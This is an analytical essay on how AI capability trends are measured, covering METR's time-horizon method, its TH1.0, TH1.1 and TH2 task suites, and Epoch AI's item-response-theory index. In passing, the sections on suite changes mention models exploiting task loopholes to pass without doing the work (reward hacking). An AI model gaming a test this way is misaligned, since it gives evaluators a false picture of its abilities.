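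SIMEX also brings the horizon estimates from different curves closer together. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, and SIMEX lowers this by only 6%. With SIMEX, four different curves give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, which suggests that noise in the task lengths caused much of their disagreement. On the private tasks alone, the same four curves give between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

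The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR therefore can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% for the strongest models.

The correction barely changes the 50% horizons of models older than Opus 4.5, so it both lowers and flattens the end of the trend line. GPT-5 came out six months before Opus 4.6, and the doubling time between the two models is about two and a half months using the published figures, or about three and a half months using the corrected figure for Opus 4.6.

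### What failed attempts and stronger baseliners would change

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 analysis of the uncertainty in human times accounts for small numbers of attempts, tasks with only an estimated time, and failed attempts. Although the times are noisy, this widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because the choice of tasks already makes the intervals wide.

The failed attempts matter more. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, finishing it would have taken them more than ten hours, but METR's average leaves this out. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR had expected that counting them would give longer task lengths. It left them out because a person who stops for an unrelated reason reveals little about how long the task is. That concern still has some force, so the rise may be too large.

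Counting failures and correcting for noise change the newest horizons in opposite directions. If both adjustments apply fully to Opus 4.6 and multiply, its horizon is 6 to 18% below METR's published figure. That figure may be more accurate than the SIMEX result suggests, but only because two errors happen to offset each other.

Neither counting failures nor a general error in human times changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even if counting failures raised the oldest models' horizons by 28% and the newest models' by 47%, the newest would gain only 0.2 of a doubling relative to the oldest. The general error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but this is a change in *a*, which should not affect the slope according to the derivation.

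ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks. If they did, b would be below 1 and progress would be faster than the trend line shows. For example, if the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the shortest, b would be about 0.92 over a 10,000-fold range, and a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a real one of about six and a half. The effect could be larger over the past year or two, for the same reason that exaggerated times on long tasks matter more over a short period.

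This error would work against the probable overestimation of the longest tasks, and outsiders can't tell which is larger. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for it.

### Whether equal multiples of time are equal steps

Even exact human times might be a poor measure of how hard tasks are for AI, though they worked well on METR's original suite. Kwa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of a task's length and the models' average success on it, with models succeeding less often on longer tasks. The average correlation between one model's results and another's was only 0.73. Some of the strength of the 0.91 correlation comes from the wide range of task lengths, since almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate a three-second question from an eight-hour project.

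The link between human completion time and difficulty for AI is weaker elsewhere. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) finds a correlation of only 0.42 between the two on 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks. When the researchers left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its human times from the others, the strength of the relationship varied widely between benchmarks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR would expect price to reflect engineers' hours fairly well and doesn't know why OpenAI found no relationship.

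Time horizons can also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as operating a website from what is on the screen, than for software and reasoning. Extending a software trend line with computer-use tasks would therefore make it drop by five to seven doublings where the two sets of tasks meet, even if both were labelled correctly in human hours and no model had got worse. Human time is a more reliable link between METR's tasks and longer tasks of the same kind than between different kinds of work.

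Nguyen and Fithian looked for a similar mismatch inside METR's suite, using results from 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, f:

log-odds of success for AI j on a task of length t = α_j − β f(log t)

Here α_j is the AI's ability, β is a steepness that all the AIs share, and f converts human time into difficulty. The curve f is a monotone spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces that never falls. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline for each AI, which predicted no better than a logistic curve with a common steepness. Nguyen and Fithian use the same f for every AI, so all 26 sets of results help determine its shape.

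They also fitted a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around f. Tasks in the same family tend to deviate from f together, and repeated attempts by one AI at the same task count as partly redundant. To test both versions, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions did better than the logistic curve with a common steepness on all 12 measures, although for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

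The fitted curve is close to a straight line except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The coefficient b cannot describe this problem, because equal multiples of human time could be unequal steps in difficulty even if METR had timed every task perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given, including the 29% that are estimates, so errors in those times might explain some of the flatness.

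They recommend that readers look at two diagnostic plots alongside any time horizon. The first plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time, with f drawn through the points. Human time predicts difficulty well where f rises steeply compared with the scatter around it. For comparison, the plot includes a line with the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. By this standard, human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole, but poorly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

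The second plot shows the predicted chance of success against AI release date, with one curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Wide gaps between the curves mean that task length makes a large difference to the chance of success. The curves for 4 minutes and 15 minutes are close together, so a small improvement is enough to take an AI from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one. Two AIs with those horizons differ little in their chances of success at any of the seven lengths.

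Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the AIs' abilities, α_j, rescaled to fit METR's chart but not converted into hours. These points almost coincided with METR's published horizons and were visibly closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's formula cannot fit the flat stretch, so in that region its results reflect an AI's overall ability on the suite better than they reflect human working time. This supports the general shape of METR's trend line, even though some of its older points give the wrong number of minutes.

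Researchers could avoid the problem by plotting ability directly. But they would lose the main advantage of human time, because a new task cannot be placed on an ability scale until AIs of known ability have attempted it.

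## What changed when METR extended its task suite

METR extended its suite in January 2026 and again in November. Each extension tests how consistently human working time measures task difficulty across suites. If it is consistent, a model should get about the same horizon from the new tasks as from the old ones, and the trend line should keep its slope. METR ran some of the same models on both the old suite and the January one, so their horizons can be compared directly. The November extension went far beyond the old ceiling, but its task lengths are much less certain.

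### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

On 29 January, METR (2026) replaced the 170 tasks of TH1.0 with the 228 of TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed 53 of those it kept. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original paper. The tasks that METR removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work (reward hacking). Only 102 tasks are identical in both suites, less than half of TH1.1. Of the 53 changed tasks, 26 got a new human completion time, so a model could pass the same tasks as before and still get a different time horizon.

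The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14, and it estimated the other lengths. The extra tasks still narrowed the confidence intervals of the strongest models. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1.0 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But the bootstrap treats every task length as exact, including the 26 estimates, so the real gain in precision is smaller. Wide intervals returned three weeks later, when METR added Opus 4.6. Even after the March correction to the fitting program, the upper end of that model's interval is 5.5 times its estimate.

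METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1.0. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the program that lets a model run commands. Others were far behind the best models at release, so they would hardly have affected the trend. METR's comparison lists horizons on both suites for seven models.

| Model | Release | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change in doublings |
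|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +0.6 |
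| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.1 |

These figures date from before METR corrected its fitting program in March 2026, but the mistake affected both suites.

The new horizons generally lie within the old confidence intervals, as METR notes, although the later version of GPT-4 falls just below its old interval, which started at 4 minutes. Most of the changes look harmless individually, but they follow a pattern. The horizons fell for both versions of GPT-4, hardly changed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and rose for every stronger model.

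The formula for errors in human times, log M = a + b log T, describes this pattern well if T is a model's horizon on the old suite (TH1.0) and M is its horizon on the new one (TH1.1). Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives b ≈ 1.26, so two models that were four doublings apart on TH1.0 are about five doublings apart on TH1.1. On the fitted line, the two suites agree at about one hour, and TH1.1 gives shorter horizons below that point and longer ones above it.

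### How the line tilted

The later version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out 749 days apart, and on TH1.0 their horizons were 8.5 minutes and 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes). The doubling time between them was

749 ÷ log₂(289 / 8.5) = 749 ÷ 5.09 = 147 days, or 4.8 months

Replacing GPT-4's horizon with the new 3.6 minutes, and changing nothing else, gives

749 ÷ log₂(289 / 3.6) = 749 ÷ 6.33 = 118 days, or 3.9 months

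The measured pace of progress rose by almost a quarter, although Opus 4.5 did no better than before. The trend line became steeper because its early end dropped. Also using the new horizon for Opus 4.5 shortens the doubling time only slightly more, to 3.8 months.

This calculation only illustrates the effect. METR's own trend uses all the models that were at the frontier when they were released. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days on TH1.0 and 131 days on TH1.1. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, which is roughly how much shorter the doubling time became. The difference looks bigger as annual growth, with the horizon growing 4.6-fold a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

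Part of that difference could have come from the models, since METR had 17 frontier models on TH1.0 and only 11 on TH1.1. But a least-squares line through the horizons of the seven models in the table has a doubling time of 174 days on TH1.0 and 138 days on TH1.1. That is almost exactly the same proportional change, so the tasks must account for nearly all of the difference. Changing only the two GPT-4 horizons to their TH1.1 values produces about three quarters of the increase in slope.

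METR changed its testing software at the same time, but it attributes only a small part of the shift in time horizons to that. The trend line also steepened when METR ran three models on both suites with the old software, so that only the tasks differed. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56 minutes, and o3's rose from 94 minutes to 116.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the TH1.0 confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR adds that this interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. A shift of this size is therefore more surprising than the interval suggests. It is also at least twice as large as any change ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times, so a doubling time can be robust to errors in the task lengths and still depend on which tasks are in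 the suite.

Over shorter periods the two suites disagree even more. On TH1.0, GPT-4 appears to have improved during 2023, from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes in eight months. On TH1.1, its two versions are practically equal. The two suites even disagree about whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2025:

| Period | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 (April to August 2025) | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
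| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 (August to November 2025) | 3.4 months | 6.2 months |

The pace appears to have doubled under TH1.0 but dropped by more than a quarter under TH1.1, even though both columns use the same models and release dates. With horizons this uncertain, comparing three models over seven months can't establish even whether the pace rose or fell.

### How the mix of tasks affects a horizon

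METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls the result a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Nguyen and Fithian formalize this idea by defining a model's success curve as its average chance of success on tasks of length t drawn from a distribution D. The definition of a horizon therefore includes D. A different suite represents a different D, so a model can have two different horizons that are both correct.

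Suppose that tasks of the same length come in several kinds, such as debugging, training a small model and breaking into a test server. The model's chance of success at length t is then

p(t) = Σ wₖ(t) pₖ(t)

where wₖ(t) is the share of kind k among tasks of that length and pₖ(t) is the model's success rate on that kind. A new suite changes the shares. If a model is equally good at every kind, this makes no difference to its horizon, but current models are much better at some kinds of work than at others.

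For example, a weak model might pass 80% of ten-minute tasks that mostly require knowledge and 20% of those that require many steps. If the suite has equal numbers of both, the model passes 50% and has a horizon of ten minutes. If a new suite has three many-step tasks for every knowledge task, it passes 35%. If the mix changes this way at every task length, the model's horizon falls to about five and a half minutes with a steepness β of 1, or about three and a half with a β of 0.6. A stronger model that passes 95% of the knowledge tasks and 90% of the many-step tasks would fall only from 92.5% to 91.25% at ten minutes. Its horizon depends mainly on much longer tasks, where the mix may have changed in the opposite direction. The trend line's slope then changes even though the human time estimates are all correct and the models are the same.

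METR points out in its March 2026 study that TH1.1 has few tasks for the wide range of lengths it covers, so the kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly influence the measured horizon. A clear example is the cybersecurity contests that *How to game the METR plot* identified among TH1.0's two- to four-hour tasks. Adding other kinds of task in that range would lengthen the measured horizon of a model that was good at software but poor at cybersecurity.

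GPT-4's horizon is especially sensitive to changes in the task suite. Both its old and new values lie between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. GPT-4's success rate therefore stays close to 50% over a wide range of task lengths, and adding or removing a few tasks can shift the fitted curve's 50% point by several minutes. GPT-4's measured capability may be nearly the same on both suites even though its horizon in minutes differs. Since GPT-4 accounts for most of the increase in slope, the steeper line is weak evidence that capability grew faster than METR had thought.

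Removing flawed tasks can also change the slope of the trend line. Say a suite has ten tasks of the same length, two of which have a scoring error that fails every solution. A strong model passes six of the ten and a weak one passes one. Without the two broken tasks, the strong model passes six of eight, which doubles its odds of success from 1.5 to 3. The weak model passes one of eight, and its odds rise only from 0.11 to 0.14. Both models' horizons become more accurate, but the strong model's grows more.

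Loopholes can have the opposite effect. A model that exploits one passes without doing the intended work, unless METR's reviewers notice and re-score the attempt. Removing the task then shortens the horizon of the models that used the loophole. METR removed or repaired tasks with both kinds of flaw, so the number of changes doesn't show whether they made the slope steeper or shallower. Better tasks are worth having, but the old and new slopes then measure different things, so a difference between them isn't evidence that AI progress itself changed.

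### Why the long-run slope did not change

Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both suites. METR could not really test whether the long-run trend depends on the tasks, though, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have no horizons on TH1.1. It used their TH1.0 horizons for the early part of both trend lines.

Joining the two suites in this way also creates a bend. GPT-3.5's horizon comes from TH1.0, and those of later models come from TH1.1. The first version of GPT-4 has a horizon 0.6 of a doubling lower on TH1.1 than on TH1.0, so the joined line shows less progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than TH1.0 did, and more afterwards. METR reports that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well. Any apparent speed-up after 2023 on the joined chart is partly due to the change of suite.

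If TH1.1 stretched the scale by the same factor of 1.26 down to GPT-2, the long-run doubling time would be about 156 days instead of 196. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the oldest models' horizons depend mainly on the 66 very short tasks, and METR added none of those. So 196 days remains more plausible, but METR has not confirmed it with a second instrument.

A simple conversion factor wouldn't solve the problem. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out less than four months apart, yet GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% under TH1.1 and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Even the stretched scale, with its two parameters, describes only the average change. If METR can't re-run a model, an estimate of its TH1.1 horizon could easily be wrong by half a doubling.

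### TH2 and the November 2026 trend

By late 2026 the best models were beyond the range of TH1.1. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which used the longer tasks of TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

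That doubling time, about 110 days (3.6 months), is almost identical to the TH1.0 figure for models since 2024 (109 days) and lies between the TH1.1 figures for models since 2024 (89 days) and since 2023 (131 days). Moving to much longer tasks did not change the slope greatly, though it might have if the earlier slope had depended entirely on HCAST's selection of short and medium-length tasks. But comparing 3.6 months with METR's original seven months, or with the TH1.1 figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023, means comparing different periods as well as different tasks.

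A stricter test is whether the earlier trend lines predicted the new level. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 and extending each line to 40 hours, a working week, gives these dates:

| Models used for the trend | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | April 2027 | December 2026 |
| Since 2024 | October 2026 | August 2026 |

METR had its week-long result by 20 November 2026, so three of the four forecasts were reasonably close, and only the TH1.0 trend since 2023 was clearly too slow. This agreement is better evidence for the slope than a good fit to old data, because the forecasts use tasks of at most 30 hours and the result comes from longer ones. The starting year of a trend can matter more than the choice of METR suite. In the table, changing the starting year moves the forecast by four to six months, while changing the suite moves it by about two and a half to four.

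The weak point is how METR set task lengths. Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Judging by the errors METR measured in its March study, a single estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If the errors are independent, the average error over 25 tasks would usually be within a factor of about 1.2, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel.

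An error shared by all the estimates would not cancel out across tasks. Researchers might consistently overestimate how long a week's project takes by allowing for setbacks that a good engineer would avoid. METR could check its earlier estimates only on tasks that someone eventually finished, and those checks are little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for projects several times longer.

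An error shared by the long tasks' time estimates matters more when growth is measured over a short period. Going from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to 40 hours is 1.74 doublings. If the long tasks really take two thirds of their estimated time, the new horizon is about 27 hours and the gain is only 1.15 doublings. A doubling time calculated as 3.6 months over that period would really be 5.4 months. Measured from the first version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the same error reduces the gain from 9.4 doublings to 8.8, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 3.8 months. The update therefore supports the trend since 2023 much better than it supports any claim about the pace during 2026.

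Kinniment and colleagues add robustness checks and appendices on time-horizon diagnostics, a modelling method they call MCI, and how they estimated difficulty and timed people. They also gave models a few tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on work like this to remain difficult to establish, because it is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The 3.6-month figure therefore describes work whose results can be checked, and it would be a mistake to extend it to research as a whole.

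### What a sound extension would need

Re-running old models on the new tasks matters most, because otherwise nobody can separate a change in the models from a change in the tasks. METR would not have to re-run all of the old models. On a 100-hour task, a model with GPT-4's horizon has about a 1% chance of succeeding even if its success rate falls as slowly with task length as Opus 4.6's does, so METR could safely assume that it fails.

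Two curves fit Opus 4.6's TH1.1 results about equally well. One gives a horizon of 12 hours and predicts a 22% success rate on 100-hour tasks, while the other gives a horizon of 9 hours and predicts 10%. On 30 such tasks, that means about seven passes or about three. Running Opus 4.6 on the new long tasks would therefore help settle its horizon and show whether those tasks are as hard as their estimated lengths imply.

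Testing whether two suites give the same horizon requires access to old models. METR ran the first version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new TH1.1 tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, and it could routinely do the same for any frontier model about to be withdrawn. Open-weight models would be more dependable because anyone can download and keep their files. METR has already measured several, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They were rarely the best models of their time, but a model doesn't need to be at the frontier to be useful for this comparison.

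Reporting results separately for the old tasks, the new tasks and the tasks common to both suites would show where a change in slope comes from. If a model's success rate changes on the 102 tasks that are identical in TH1.0 and TH1.1, the cause must be the testing conditions or chance. If its results on those tasks stay the same but its horizon changes, the cause is the other tasks. METR has published its data on both suites, so outsiders can make some of these comparisons. METR could also use the new tasks to test a prediction, by fitting each model's curve to the old tasks and publishing the success rates it implies for the new ones before running the models on them.

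METR would also have to choose its fitting method before seeing the results, including the shape of the curve, how to treat estimated task lengths, which models count as frontier, and the year the trend starts. On TH1.1, the doubling time is 131 days for a trend starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024, while the joined line starting in 2019 gives 196 days. Each figure is a legitimate answer to a different question, but someone who chooses among them afterwards can support very different claims about the pace of AI progress. Reviewers should also decide whether to remove a task as flawed before they know which models passed it.

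The hardest part is choosing the new tasks. METR had no rigid selection criteria for TH1.1, and says the update showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. It could decide in advance what share of the tasks at each length should be debugging, machine learning, cybersecurity and so on, and keep those shares the same from one suite to the next. Then the trend line's slope would not change by accident because the mix had changed. But TH1.1 has only about 80 task families spread over lengths from seconds to 30 hours, so many combinations of task type and length would contain one family or none. METR would have to write tasks to fill those gaps, which is slower than adding whichever tasks have passed its quality checks.

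## Joining many benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores because it has no equivalent of METR's human working times. It can therefore link two benchmarks only through models with scores on both, or through a chain of other benchmarks between them.

### From school exams to benchmarks

Item response theory began as a way to compare students who had taken different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes. If one student gets 60% on a hard exam and another gets 80% on an easy one, the percentages don't show who knows more. The theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

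chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses. In this simplest version, called the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. Students who took both exams show how much harder one exam was than the other, which puts everyone else's results on the same scale.

Some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others, so most versions of the theory add a steepness parameter for each question. This fits real data better, but Lewis points out that it makes the unit of ability less meaningful, because one more unit now changes the odds of a correct answer by different amounts on different questions.

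The ECI uses the version with a steepness, and treats each benchmark as a single question with partial credit:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve, while one that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow curve and stays useful for longer. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

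Ho and colleagues used average scores because results on individual questions are not available for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives it twice the weight, although the split adds no information.

### How Epoch AI fits the scale

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

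The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. The predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every steepness is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The ECI instead sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning to 150.

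In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian method. Barry, who wrote METR's March study and now leads Epoch AI's work on the index, argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The program draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses, favoring those that fit the scores well, instead of looking for one best set. It rescales each set so that the two reference models are at 130 and 150. Epoch AI publishes a model's average capability across the sets as its ECI, along with a 90% credible interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values.

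The two reference models have no intervals because their values are fixed. Uncertainty about the distance between them instead widens the other models' intervals, especially for models far from the reference points. Suppose GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is really 10% larger than the fitted value, relative to everything else. The scale fixes that lead at 20 points, so each point would have to cover more capability, and a model at 174 should be at 170.

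The program never uses release dates, so any steady trend has to come from the scores, as with METR's time horizon. But the scores also depend on which benchmarks people have built.

### A link worked by hand

In a simple example, benchmarks A and B each have a steepness of 1. Model 1 scores 50% on A. Model 2 scores 88% on A and 12% on B, which is harder. Model 3 scores 50% on B. Nobody has tested models 1 and 3 on the same benchmark, so model 2 is the only link between them.

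Solving the formula for the difference between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

A model's capability minus a benchmark's difficulty is 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%. Model 1's capability therefore equals A's difficulty, and model 2's capability is 2 units higher. Model 2's capability is also 2 units below B's difficulty, which equals model 3's capability. The gap from model 1 to model 3 is 2 + 2 = 4 units.

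Suppose that a tenth of A's questions have wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model would score 90%. Each score on A must then be divided by 0.9 before it goes into the formula. Model 1's 50% becomes 55.6%, which is 0.2 units above A's difficulty, and model 2's 88% becomes 97.8%, which is 3.8 units above it. The gap between them grows from 2 units to 3.6, and the gap from model 1 to model 3 is now about 5.6. The following table repeats the calculation for other ceilings.

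| Highest possible score on A | Gap from model 1 to model 2 | Gap from model 1 to model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 92% | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 89% | 4.2 | 6.2 |

The same four scores can put the three models 4 or 6 units apart, depending on how many of A's questions are faulty. Even if the ceiling is known to be 90%, one more percentage point on A for model 2 would widen the gap by 0.7 units, while one more for model 1, which is in the middle of the range, would change it by only about 0.04. A link that depends on scores near the ceiling is therefore unreliable.

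Low scores cause the same problem. If B is a multiple-choice test with ten options, guessing scores 10%, so model 2's 12% is barely better than chance. Correcting for this widens the gap between models 2 and 3 to 3.6 units as well, and the total gap to about 7.

Epoch AI normalizes scores before fitting them, and Lewis writes that it adjusts for both guessing and ceilings below 100%. The guessing rate is easy to work out, but the ceiling is known only if someone has checked the questions. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced a project to audit benchmarks, according to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the newsletter that there were four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that another four benchmarks had published too little information to be judged.

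Epoch AI's statistical model also assumes that scores vary less from their predicted values near 0% and 100% than near 50%. This is true of chance errors but not of errors from faulty questions, which distort results most near 100%. Unless the adjustment for the ceiling is accurate, the fit will treat some of its least reliable scores as precise.

B's steepness is another source of error. The example gave its value, but we could not have estimated it from model 2 alone. If the steepness were 2, model 2's score of 12% would put the model only 1 unit below B's difficulty, and the total gap would be 3. To estimate B's steepness, we need at least two models of different strength with scores on both benchmarks, so that we can compare their distance on A with their distance on B.

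Errors add up across a chain of links, because the distance from the first model to the last is the sum of the steps between them. If each of nine links has a typical error of 0.3 units and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is 0.3 × √9 = 0.9 units. If they all go in the same direction, the total is 2.7 units. Using ten shared models per link instead of one would cut the independent errors to about a third, but wouldn't reduce an error that affects all ten, such as a wrong ceiling. Benchmarks that cover a wide range help more, because they shorten the chain.

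If only the newest link is wrong, the trend line bends at its end, where people look for changes in the pace of progress.

### What Ho and colleagues found

The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources, which did not always test models in the same way. The main analysis used only data from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse.

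The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 points on the ECI. A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

They tested this result in several ways:

- They dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the scale. The median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64.
- Using a different benchmark to fix the zero and unit changed the models' relative positions very little. Including models with fewer scores produced more outliers but a similar overall picture.
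- Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the slope to 0.42.
- They compared nine recent benchmarks on which AI companies had reported results with ten on which they had not. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to about two and a half months of progress. A difference that size could easily be due to chance.

The random selections are the most useful check for a trend claim. They changed the slope by up to about a fifth in either direction, which is close to the change in METR's post-2023 trend when METR extended its suite. Like METR's bootstrap, they don't account for kinds of tests missing from the data. The comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks is weaker evidence, because with so few benchmarks it could have missed a real effect.

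Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4 units, or a little over 190 on the ECI. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives progress, and note that the same method would have slightly underestimated progress after September 2024. Their line implies an ECI of about 164 for mid-September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166. The line had reached about 166 by early November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That score is about seven months ahead of the line, although Epoch AI had changed its fitting method a week earlier, which may account for some of the difference.

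They also used the scale to estimate algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share the same training recipe. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, gave an average of 0.168. Subtracting k ln F from the capability of the best models at each date left b, which rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

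That figure is very uncertain because it depends exponentially on k. Data from one LLaMA family gives a factor of 4 and data from another gives 20, and their confidence intervals together span 1 to 50. A rougher method, based on finding later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less computation, gives a median of about 10.

The calculation also assumes that a unit of capability means the same thing everywhere on the scale. In Epoch AI's early results, no model in the three LLaMA families reached 130 on the ECI, but Ho and colleagues applied the k from those families to frontier models that scored up to 150. If a unit near the top is easier or harder to gain than one lower down, the factor of 6 is wrong even if every benchmark score is right.

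### What a point means

Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. For example, the percentage difference between two models depends on the scale chosen. GPT-5's score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 126, but on the scale Ho and colleagues use, the difference is 66%, from 1.60 to 2.65. If Epoch AI subtracted 120 from every score, GPT-5's score would be five times GPT-4's.

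For the same reason, "exponential growth in ECI" has no clear meaning. But a steady rise in ECI does imply exponential growth in the odds of success on a benchmark. Epoch AI puts the recent pace at 14 points a year, which by the formula multiplies the odds by about 3 each year on WeirdML and about 19 on ARC-AGI. Whether progress is called linear or exponential depends partly on the unit, so the linear ECI trend doesn't contradict METR's exponential one.

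A claim that progress is twice as fast as before stays true if the scale's zero or unit changes, because it compares one difference with another. But it holds only if equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability. Epoch AI says that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this equality comes from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes. On a logistic curve with a steepness of 1, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are equally spaced in capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the step from 50% to 73% would be about three times as large as the step from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did.

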